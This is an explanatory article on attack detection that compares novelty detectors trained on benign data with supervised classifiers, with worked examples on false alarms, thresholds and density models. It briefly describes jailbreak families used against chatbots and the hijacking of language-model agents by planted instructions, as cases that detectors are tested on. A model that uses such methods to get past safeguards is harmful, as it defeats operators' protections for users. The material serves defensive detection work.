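# Novelty detection or supervised classification: when a detector trained only on benign data is worth its cost

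## Two ways to detect an attack

Attack detection is the automatic search for hostile inputs among a computer system's ordinary traffic. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, companies to find network intruders, and chatbot operators to find prompts written to make a language model misbehave. Attacks are usually rare, and attackers want to go unnoticed.

There are two basic ways to build a detector. A *novelty detector*, also called an anomaly detector or one-class detector, learns only from benign data, meaning inputs from ordinary use with no attacks among them. It flags any input that looks unlike that data. A *supervised classifier* learns from examples labelled benign or attack, and flags any input that looks more like the attacks.

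The novelty detector needs no examples of attacks and might catch a new kind, but it can also flag harmless events that are unusual. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a business traveller who checks email from a hotel computer and gets a warning that someone is trying to log in to the account. A classifier trained on many real account thefts may make fewer mistakes of that sort, but there is no guarantee of how it will treat a theft unlike its examples.

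Detecting attacks on chatbots is the newest of these uses. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, where a family is a group of attacks made in the same way. Some families append a string of characters, found by computer search, that weakens the refusal. Others translate the request into Zulu, split it into innocent-looking parts or add persuasive arguments. The same harmful request can therefore be worded in ways that have almost nothing in common, which is a problem for any detector that relies only on wording.

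### Origins in intrusion detection

Both approaches took shape in intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers for break-ins and misuse. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) was a consultant's report on how a customer could make better use of its audit trails, the logs of who ran which job, when, and on which files. Its premise was that such logs could establish "normal" ranges for how people use a computer. Someone working under a stolen identity would then stand out by keeping odd hours or reading an abnormal volume of data. Legitimate users who abuse their access would be harder to detect, according to the report. Their records need not show anything abnormal, and small abuses would escape notice altogether, a limit that novelty detection still has.

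In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1986), Denning turned the idea into a general design for a real-time system that keeps statistical profiles of how users normally behave and checks new audit records against them. The design assumes only that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use, so it does not depend on any particular type of intrusion.

The rival approach was misuse detection, or signature detection, in which an expert describes a known attack and the system searches for matches. A signature differs from a supervised classifier in that a person writes the rule, whereas a classifier learns it from labelled examples. But both rely on known attacks, so both can miss new ones. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reported that when evaluators for the US defence research agency DARPA tried signature-based detectors on previously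 unknown attacks, detection rates "fell sharply". Axelsson also noted that an attacker can gradually train an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Proposals to run both kinds of detector together date from 1988.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still describes the division in nearly the same terms. Misuse detection is precise on known attacks, while anomaly detection can find new ones but raises more false alarms. The paper also says that misuse systems "fail entirely" on novel variants, which is a stronger claim than the drop Axelsson described.

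### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A hypothetical service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks and 999,900 are benign. The operator does not know which are which. A detector gives each request a *score*, which is higher the more suspicious the request looks, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*.

Many novelty detectors fit a model of benign data and measure the *density*, written p(x), which is how much probability the model assigns around a new input. A low density gives a high score. A classifier compares the input with both benign and attack examples, and its ideal score is the likelihood ratio, the input's density under attacks divided by its density under benign data.

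Once the threshold is set, two numbers describe the detector's performance. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign requests that raise an alarm, so a rate of 1% means 9,999 false alarms a day. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, so a rate of 90% means the detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that flags everything catches every attack but also flags every benign request. A detection rate therefore means little without the *operating point*, which is the false-positive rate at which the operator chooses to run the detector.

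Choosing an operating point takes no attack examples. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator scores a set of benign requests and sets the threshold so that only the top 1% exceed it. This works for both novelty detectors and classifiers, but the threshold is reliable only if the benign set resembles real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set one jailbreak detector, running on the language model Llama-2, to flag 5% of a curated collection of benign instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, it flagged 23.6% of the benign ones. In the million-request service, those rates would produce about 50,000 and 236,000 false alarms a day, respectively.

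Researchers often summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign request. The name is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use, it can be high even when the detector is useless in practice. Suppose all 100 attacks score higher than 98% of the benign requests but lower than the remaining 2%. The AUROC is 0.98, but the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is above every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them. Tehabsim and colleagues found less extreme cases, with high AUROC but low detection of particular jailbreak families.

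Comparisons between detectors also go wrong when the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are measured under different conditions. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues that both must come from the same detector, decision rule and evaluation set, since a lower false-alarm rate may only mean that the detector misses more attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports both rates for two kinds of detector, using simulated logs of about 620,000 events with 52 attack cases. Signatures found 73% of the cases but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A set of behaviour baselines, which are novelty detectors of the kind Denning had in mind, found 56% with 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the signatures found none of the cases and the baselines found about 7%.

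This is also the opposite of the usual expectation that methods built on known attacks are more precise. Axelsson had pointed out that a signature written in general terms catches more variations of an attack but also flags more innocent activity, so its author can trade coverage against false alarms. Simulated logs can't show how often real signatures are this general, but they do give a reason not to infer a detector's false-positive rate from its type.

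### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

In the million-request service, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 112 is an attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, which is 90 false alarms a day from 999,900 benign requests.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are attacks, which is the detector's *precision*, is

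πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

In the running case π is 0.0001, so F carries a weight almost ten thousand times that of D. Keeping D at 90% and changing only F gives these figures:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |
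| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

Catching more of the attacks barely reduces the share of alarms that are false. A detector that caught all 100 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would still be wrong in 99 out of 100 alarms.

Axelsson brought this argument to intrusion detection, first at a conference in 1999 and then in a fuller article in 2000. The *base-rate fallacy* is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Attacks occur at the same rate in the running case. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

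Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off." No one had yet run experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

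When Axelsson compared published test results with this requirement, every anomaly detector in the comparison had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based system came close to the required rate. The comparison was limited because only one suitable report on anomaly detection existed at the time, and it provides little evidence about detectors built since. The arithmetic still applies to newer detectors, but the number of false alarms depends on what the detector judges. If the million requests came in sessions of ten and the detector judged whole sessions, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

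Evaluations of new detectors still tend to hide the problem because their test sets contain far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker can hijack such an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. In these evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The paper also reports that its own detector, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of only 0.076 if 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alarms for each true one.

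Under this formula, precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. On a test set that was half attacks, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 80%. With one attack in 10,000, as in the running case, it would raise roughly 2,500 false alarms for each true one. Whether such a ratio is tolerable depends on how much effort it takes to investigate an alarm and how much damage a missed attack does.

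### Three kinds of training data

Clean benign data is harder to get than the definition of a novelty detector suggests. Researchers loosely apply the labels "unsupervised" and "semi-supervised" to three situations that an operator needs to keep apart. *ICLAD* (Wei and Armanfard, 2026) separates them clearly.

In the *one-class* setting, all the training data is benign. The operator of the million-request service would have such data after removing every attack from its logs. If the operator trains on last month's raw log instead, the setting is *unsupervised* in the strict sense, because the log holds 30 million unlabelled requests, about 3,000 of them attacks. If analysts have confirmed and labelled a few dozen of those attacks, the setting is *semi-supervised*. The remaining unlabelled requests are mostly benign, but nobody has checked them.

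Other authors use the words differently. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, call a detector unsupervised even when its users assume the training data is clean. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes training on normal samples alone as semi-supervised. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) had already criticized this term for covering two settings, one with labelled attacks and one without. To interpret a published result, readers therefore have to check what the training set contained.

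ICLAD is a model that reads a table of training rows and then scores new rows by how anomalous they look. Wei and Armanfard tested a version prepared only for clean data on 57 datasets. Its average AUROC was 84.0 out of 100 when the training rows were clean and 68.3 when they included unlabelled anomalies. A version prepared for this contamination scored 74.8 on the contaminated data. The clean and contaminated tests also split the data differently, so contamination may not explain the whole drop, but the second version's 6.5-point advantage is fair evidence that wrongly assuming clean data reduces performance.

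Anomalies made up roughly 3% to 39% of those datasets, but attacks make up only 0.01% of a raw log from the million-request service. Leftover attacks would probably do much less damage in the running case. The worry is greater where an attacker can deliberately plant examples in the training data, a possibility that Masakuna and colleagues list beside innocent causes such as faulty labels.

A few labelled attacks can improve detection a good deal. When Wei and Armanfard labelled 5% of the anomalies, nearly all the methods designed to use such labels did better than ICLAD without any. But the labelled anomalies and the test anomalies came from random splits of the same datasets, so the detectors were tested on the kinds of anomaly they had been trained on.

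## What each detector assumes about unseen attacks

Labelled attacks help a detector find more attacks of the same kinds, but an operator also needs to know how it will treat kinds that nobody has labelled. According to statistical theory, novelty detectors and supervised classifiers solve the same problem under different assumptions about where attacks lie among all possible inputs.

### The best detector for a known attack

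Suppose the operator knew the density of benign requests, p₀(x), and the density of attacks, p₁(x), and could accept a false-positive rate of 1%. No detector with that false-positive rate can catch more attacks than one that flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, p₁(x)/p₀(x), with the threshold set so that 1% of benign inputs exceed it. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved this result, known as the *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

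The proof compares the likelihood-ratio detector with any rival that has the same false-positive rate. Inputs that both detectors flag don't affect the comparison. Because the false-positive rates are equal, the inputs that only the likelihood-ratio detector flags contain the same share, b, of the benign data as the inputs that only the rival flags. Every input that only the likelihood-ratio detector flags has a ratio of at least the threshold, t, so together these inputs contain at least t × b of the attacks. Every input that only the rival flags has a ratio below t, so together these contain at most t × b of the attacks, and the rival can't catch more attacks than the likelihood-ratio detector.

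The lemma does not determine whether 1% is the right rate. Neyman and Pearson left that choice to the investigator, and compared it to a court's choice between risking convicting the innocent and risking acquitting the guilty.

In practice the operator doesn't know either density, and a classifier estimates their ratio from labelled examples. If a share s of the training examples are attacks, the ideal classifier gives input x the attack probability

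s·p₁(x) / (s·p₁(x) + (1 − s)·p₀(x))

This probability rises with the likelihood ratio for any value of s. A classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign requests can therefore still rank inputs correctly in a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack, although the operator has to reset the threshold. But p₁ is the density of the attacks in the training set, so the lemma's guarantee does not extend to other attacks.

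A novelty detector estimates only p₀ and flags inputs where it is low. This ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ if p₁ is constant, meaning that attacks are spread evenly over the input space. (Strictly, they need to be even only where benign data occur, because flagging anything elsewhere causes no false alarms.) *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) points out that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption implicitly, and calls the cases where it holds "extremely unlikely".

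### An example with one feature

Suppose the detector uses one number for each request, such as the logarithm of its size. On a suitable scale, benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Requests from the known attack have the same variance but a mean of +3.

The likelihood ratio is exp(3x − 4.5), which increases with x, so the ideal classifier flags every value above some cut-off. For a 1% false-positive rate, the cut-off is 2.33. Attack values are normally distributed with a mean 0.67 standard deviations above that, so the classifier catches 75% of them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector can catch more at this false-positive rate.

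The benign density falls off equally on both sides of 0, so the novelty detector flags both tails. Each tail gets half of the permitted false alarms, which puts the cut-offs at −2.58 and +2.58. The upper cut-off is 0.42 standard deviations below the attack's mean, so the detection rate is 66%. That is nine percentage points lower than if the upper tail got all of the permitted false alarms, because this attack almost never appears in the lower tail.

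A new attack with a mean of −3 reverses the comparison. The novelty detector catches 66% of it, by symmetry. The classifier's cut-off is 5.33 standard deviations above the attack's mean, so it catches about one attack in 20 million. Flagging requests at random would have caught 1%. The classifier does worse than that because it gives a request at −3 a lower attack score than an ordinary request at 0.

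| Attack | Classifier trained on the +3 attack | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean +2 | 37% | 28% |
| Mean +3 | 75% | 66% |
| Mean +5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mean −3 | about 0% | 66% |
| Tightly concentrated at 0 | 0% | 0% |

The classifier had no examples of the attacks at +2 and +5 either, and it still beats the novelty detector on both. For any attack with a positive mean and the same variance, the likelihood ratio rises with x, so the cut-off at 2.33 is best for all of them. A new attack is a problem for a classifier only when it departs from benign data in a different direction from the known attacks.

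Neyman and Pearson studied essentially this case and found that no single region is best when the mean may lie on either side. In a related example, they suggested favouring the alternatives that seem more probable in advance. An operator could do that here by setting the thresholds so that 0.9% of benign requests fall in the upper tail and 0.1% in the lower. The detector would then catch 74% of the attack at +3 and 46% of the attack at −3. That is one percentage point less of the known attack than the classifier catches, and 46 points more of the new one.

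The last row of the table is an attack whose values all lie very close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Automated requests that all have the same ordinary size would look like this. Both detectors miss it completely, but flagging only values within 0.0125 of zero would catch 79% of these attacks at the same 1% false-positive rate. Nobody would choose that region without some evidence about the attack, because the requests in it are the most ordinary ones. Attackers can also try to match the distribution of benign requests exactly. If they succeeded, every detector would catch 1% of the attack at a 1% false-positive rate, and the operator would need to measure something else.

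### Low density depends on a reference distribution

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that the assumption of evenly spread attacks is part of the definition of the problem, even though a novelty detector never uses an attack example. They had made the core argument more briefly in *Density Level Detection is Classification*.

Their argument starts from the fact that a density is always defined relative to a reference. Let μ be a reference distribution that the designer chooses, and let h(x) be the density of benign data relative to μ. If h(x) is 2, inputs near x are twice as common among benign data as under μ. The novelty detector flags x when h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ.

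If the designer draws artificial points from μ, labels them as attacks, and mixes ρ of them with each benign point, then near any input x there will be h(x) benign points for every ρ artificial ones. A classifier that minimizes errors on this mixture calls x benign when benign points are in the majority, that is, when h(x) is greater than ρ. It therefore draws the same boundary as the novelty detector.

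In the one-feature example, the reference could be uniform between −10 and +10. The benign density at the cut-offs of ±2.58 is 0.0145, which is 0.29 times the reference density of 0.05. The mixture that reproduces those cut-offs therefore has 0.29 artificial points for each benign one, or about 78% benign data and 22% artificial points. If the designer replaces the uniform points with real attacks centred at +3 and changes nothing else, the same procedure trains a supervised classifier.

 

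Steinwart and colleagues stress that the reference and the threshold together define what counts as an anomaly. Even the choice of units matters. Suppose the operator models the density of request sizes instead of the density of their logarithms. Attacks spread evenly over sizes are not spread evenly over logarithms, so the low-density region moves. On the logarithmic scale, the cut-offs become −4.33 and +2.33. With the same benign data and false-positive rate, the detector now catches 75% of the attack at +3 but only 9% of the attack at −3, down from 66%.

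Designers can also use this argument to compare novelty detectors without any attacks. They count how many benign inputs each detector flags and how many reference points it accepts. Between two detectors with the same false-positive rate, the one that accepts fewer reference points is better. Steinwart and colleagues tried this on 16 months of outgoing traffic from one computer, summarised as twelve features per hour. Against a uniform reference, their classifier and a mixture of normal distributions did much better than a single normal distribution or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around benign data without using a reference. The researchers acknowledge that this choice of reference may have put the one-class machine at a disadvantage.

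Such a comparison measures how well a detector would catch uniformly spread attacks. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a detector can be nearly ideal by this measure and still perform poorly on real intrusions if they are distributed differently from the reference distribution. Without labels, the designer can only guess the right reference from prior knowledge.

### Why many features weaken a novelty detector

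The even-spread assumption reduces detection more when a detector uses many features, as real detectors do. Suppose each request has 100 independent features, normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in benign data, and the known attack shifts one of them by 3. The other 99 features have the same distribution in attacks and benign requests, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The ideal classifier therefore uses only the shifted feature and still catches 75% of these attacks.

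The novelty detector has to score each request on all 100 features. The joint density of independent standard normal features depends only on the sum of their squares, so that sum is the detector's score. For benign requests the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, and a threshold of 135.8 flags 1% of them. An attack that shifts one feature by 3 standard deviations raises the average by only 3², to 109, so the detector flags only about 5% of attacks.

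| Number of features | Ideal classifier, known attack | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 66% |
| 10 | 75% | 26% |
| 100 | 75% | 5% |

If a new attack shifts a different feature by 3, the classifier catches 1% of it, the same as chance, and the novelty detector still catches 5%. In the million-request service, the classifier catches one attack a day and the novelty detector catches five, with the same number of false alarms. The novelty detector's advantage on new attacks is now small. The shift would have to be about 6.7 for its detection rate to return to 66%.

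A designer can do better by making a more specific assumption about attacks. A detector that flags a request when any single feature is more than 3.89 from zero also has a 1% false-positive rate. It catches just under 20% of attacks that shift one feature by 3, whichever feature it is. Attacks that shift all 100 features by 0.3 add the same 9 to the sum of squares. This detector catches less than 2% of them, while the sum of squares still catches 5%. Neither detector was trained on attack examples, and each does well only on the kind of attack that suits its score.

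These figures assume that the designer knows the benign density exactly. Estimating it from data becomes harder as features are added. Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, extended the reference-distribution argument to neural networks and proved how fast the error approaches its minimum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as

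n^(−α(q + 1) / (d + α(q + 2)))

Here n is the smaller of the numbers of benign and artificial examples, d is the number of features, α measures how smooth the benign density is, and q measures how clearly the two classes separate near the boundary. The main intrusion dataset has 119 features after encoding, so with α and q both equal to 1, the exponent is −1/61, and halving the guaranteed error would take 2⁶¹ times as much data. Real traffic is evidently easier than this worst case, since the network's accuracy levelled off within the roughly 54,000 benign training examples available.

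Sampling the reference uniformly is also an inefficient way to train a novelty detector in a very high-dimensional space, as Kliger and Fleishman (2018) observe in *Novelty Detection with GAN*. In the 100-feature example, if the reference is uniform between −10 and +10 in every feature, only about one point in 10⁶³ falls inside the region that the detector should accept. Almost all the artificial points are far from the benign data, so a classifier trained on them learns little about where the boundary should be.

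Zhou and colleagues argue that a model which has learned the boundary of normal behaviour can flag any number of types of anomaly. This holds for attacks that fall outside the boundary. They also report that some attacks are hard to find because the recorded features miss what distinguishes them, such as when an attacker secretly relays traffic between two machines on a local network. Recording more features could help detect such attacks, but every feature that is irrelevant to an attack makes that attack harder for a density-based detector to notice.

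### What unlabelled traffic adds

Most operators also have recent traffic that contains some unidentified attacks. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, showed that such traffic can in principle replace labelled attacks. The operator trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish a clean benign sample from the unlabelled traffic, then sets the threshold using clean benign data.

This sounds unpromising, because nearly all the unlabelled traffic is benign too. But if a share π of it consists of attacks, its density is (1 − π)p₀(x) + πp₁(x). Dividing by the benign density gives

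(1 − π) + π · p₁(x)/p₀(x)

This quantity increases with the likelihood ratio, so it ranks inputs in the same order. The detector that best separates unlabelled traffic from clean traffic is therefore also the best at detecting the attacks, at every false-positive rate. The operator doesn't need to know π, as long as it is above zero.

Blanchard and colleagues call this *semi-supervised novelty detection*. Unlike the semi-supervised setting described earlier, it uses no labelled attacks.

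The method can find the attack concentrated at 0, which both earlier detectors missed, because requests that look ordinary individually produce a visible excess in large numbers. In a month of the million-request service, about 300,000 benign requests fall within 0.0125 of zero, along with about 2,370 of the 3,000 attacks. If the clean sample is equally large, the two counts typically differ by about 770 through chance, so the excess is roughly three times the chance difference. In a single day, the attack could not be detected because the excess would be only 79, against a chance difference of about 140.

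The result depends on several conditions:

- The unlabelled traffic must contain attacks. If π is zero, the classifier is trying to separate two samples from the same distribution and can only guess.
- Benign requests must have the same distribution in both samples. In the example above, if the share of benign requests near zero rose from 1% to 1.01%, it would add 3,000 requests, more than the attacks do.
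- The clean sample must really be clean, and the proof requires both samples to consist of independent draws.
- There must be enough data. The bound on the extra missed attacks is proportional to 1/π, and the sampling error in it shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. Going from 10% attacks to 0.01% would therefore take about a million times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

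Blanchard and colleagues tested the method on 18 benchmark datasets, treating one class as benign and the other as anomalous. They varied the share of anomalies in the unlabelled data and estimated densities in the same way for both methods. Four of the datasets show the range of results, given here as AUROC:

| Dataset (features) | Benign data only | With unlabelled data, 50% anomalies | 10% anomalies | No anomalies |
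|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (2) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| Heart (13) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Waveform (21) | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Splice (60) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

On the splice data, the novelty detector does worse than guessing because anomalies tend to lie where the estimated benign density is high. Attacks that look more normal than normal data can therefore occur in practice. Unlabelled data helps a great deal on splice, even with 10% anomalies. On the small heart dataset, 10% is too few, and the novelty detector does better than the method using unlabelled data. Across all 18 datasets, the novelty detector had the better average rank at 10% and 20% anomalies, and the method using unlabelled data had the better rank at 50%. The lowest non-zero share tested is a thousand times the share of attacks in the million-request service.

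Blanchard and colleagues add uniformly distributed points to the unlabelled data in case it contains too few attacks. If it contains none, these points are all that distinguishes the two samples, and the classifier becomes an ordinary novelty detector. The artificial points matter less when there are many attacks. With 10% anomalies, adding one uniform point for every two unlabelled examples gave the best average rank of the five methods they compared.

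Operators can learn from unlabelled traffic only about attacks that are already in it. For an attack family that first appears next month, the operator must still assume where attacks might lie. The operator also cannot use the traffic to confirm that it contains no attacks. Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower bound on π, which can establish with a chosen level of confidence that some attacks are present, provided that benign traffic has not changed. They also prove that no useful upper bound exists for continuous data without further assumptions, because attacks can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from benign requests.

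## Building a detector from benign data alone

To build a novelty detector, the operator collects and cleans benign data, chooses how to represent it, fits a model, turns the model's output into a score, and sets a threshold using benign data held out from fitting.

### Benign data and its representation

Suppose the operator of the million-request service starts with four weeks of logs and cleans them by removing any attacks found through existing signatures, incident reports and a manual look at the strangest requests. But if analysts also delete harmless oddities, such as a business traveller logging in from a hotel, the detector will raise alarms on them later.

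The operator can fit the model on the first three weeks and use the fourth to set the threshold. Splitting by date is safer than splitting at random, because a random split puts near-identical requests from the same script in both parts. The held-out requests then resemble the training data more than future traffic will.

The next choice is how to represent the data for the model. A network connection usually becomes a row of features, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. A chatbot prompt can stay as text, or a neural network can turn it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises it.

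A representation can discard the features that distinguish an attack from benign data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far each image's internal features lay from those of the known classes. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier's training task did not require features that separate cats from dogs.

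Larger classifiers often had useful features, but irrelevant ones masked them, as in the 100-feature example above. Keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

### Models and their scores

An *isolation forest* is a common cheap baseline. It consists of about 100 trees, each built from a random sample of perhaps 256 benign requests. At every branch, the program picks a random feature and a random cut-off, and it continues until each request is alone. Unusual requests tend to end up alone after few splits. If h is a request's average number of splits and c is the average expected for a sample of that size (10.2 for 256), the score is

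2^(−h/c)

A request that takes 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5. Training takes seconds on an ordinary processor. Most programs stop each tree at eight levels and estimate the remaining splits, so scoring a request takes at most 800 comparisons.

A *one-class support vector machine* compares each new request with stored benign ones. Training chooses weights αᵢ for the benign examples xᵢ and an offset ρ. With the usual measure of similarity, the detector flags x when

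Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) < ρ

The constant γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The operator also sets ν, which is both the largest share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary and the smallest share that the machine has to store. With a million examples and ν at 1%, it stores at least 10,000 and compares every new request with all of them. Training time grows at a rate between the square and the cube of the number of examples, so operators usually train on a sample.

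Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared 14 methods on 47 tabular datasets. The isolation forest averaged an AUROC of 0.80, better than several neural networks, and the one-class support vector machine averaged 0.66. They chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these datasets, which requires labelled anomalies, so an operator with only benign data may get worse results.

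An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input x into a short list of numbers and then produces a reconstruction x̂ from them. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². A network that has only learned to compress benign requests should reconstruct other requests badly. Training typically takes minutes to hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and scoring takes one pass through the network. But some unfamiliar inputs, such as a blank image, are easy to reconstruct. The error also depends on units, so recording a request's size in bytes instead of kilobytes multiplies that feature's contribution by a million.

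For text, the model can be a language model, which gives a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. The usual score is *perplexity*. For a prompt of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to picking each token from 20 equally likely ones. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a short attack can go undetected in a long prompt. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average loss (−log p) of 3, and an attacker adds 20 strange tokens with a loss of 10. Perplexity doubles from 20 to 40 if the prompt has 200 tokens, but rises only to 21.5 if it has 2,000.

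A ready-made language model needs no training, but its perplexity measures how far a prompt departs from general text rather than from the operator's own benign prompts. Training the model further on those prompts reduces this mismatch. Scoring takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If the operator receives a million 200-token prompts a day, a billion-parameter model can score each day's prompts in roughly an hour on one A100, a data-centre GPU, at 40% of its peak speed.

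A *normalizing flow* computes an exact density. It is a reversible network f, trained so that benign inputs land on a standard normal distribution. The density of x then follows from the density p_z of that normal distribution:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For a general network with d features, this term takes about d³ operations, so designers use layers that reduce this computation. A *coupling layer* copies half of the features and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The correction is the sum of the logarithms of the scales, and scoring takes one pass. Kim and colleagues used an early, simple flow, and its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of the 14 methods.

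A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise by predicting the random noise ε added to benign inputs during training. The squared error of its prediction ε̂, ‖ε − ε̂‖², can serve as a score when averaged over several draws of noise. A solver can also compute an exact density by moving the input along a smooth path to pure noise and adding up the stretching along the way, much as a flow does in one pass.

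In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) fitted diffusion models to image features from a classifier. Training took about 200 GPU minutes on small image collections and 1,130 on ImageNet-200, a collection with 200 classes. Their solver uses 50 steps with four network evaluations each, so computing one density takes at least 200 evaluations. Simpler density models took between a few seconds and 7.5 minutes to fit on a laptop processor.

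The extra computation brought mixed results. When the benign data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten classes, and the unfamiliar images were similar, the diffusion density had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.692 for a single normal distribution. The distance to nearby training examples, which needs no fitted model, did better than both at 0.906. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion density scored only 0.522, compared with 0.709 for the normal distribution. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes.

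| Method | Score | Training | Scoring one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Few splits needed | Seconds on a processor | Up to 800 comparisons |
| One-class support vector machine | Low similarity to benign examples | Slow beyond tens of thousands of examples | One comparison per stored example |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Minutes to hours on a GPU | One network pass |
| Language model | Perplexity | None if ready-made | One pass over the text |
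| Normalizing flow | Low density | Minutes to hours on a GPU | One network pass |
| Diffusion model | Denoising error or low density | Hours to days on a GPU | Tens to hundreds of passes |

### Setting the threshold on fresh benign data

A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. In one of the diffusion models that Järve and colleagues trained, new benign images had visibly lower densities than the training images. An operator who set the threshold from the training scores would therefore get more false alarms than planned.

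A lower target false-positive rate requires more fresh benign data. With 10,000 fresh benign requests and a 1% target, the operator sets the threshold so that 100 requests exceed it. The true rate is then between about 0.8% and 1.2%, because of sampling error. With a 0.01% target, the threshold would depend on the single highest score, and the true rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of being more than three times the target. With a million fresh requests, or one day of traffic, 100 would again exceed the threshold.

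Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) prove in *The Signal in the Noise* that calibrating their detector on benign data controls its false-positive rate. This holds even if the underlying model fits badly, because a bad fit causes missed attacks rather than extra false alarms. As with any threshold set this way, the guarantee covers only traffic that resembles the calibration data.

### When unfamiliar images look more normal than benign ones

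A threshold can set the false-positive rate, but it can't correct a score that ranks attacks as more normal than benign data. Some of the most capable density models make this kind of ranking error. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on.

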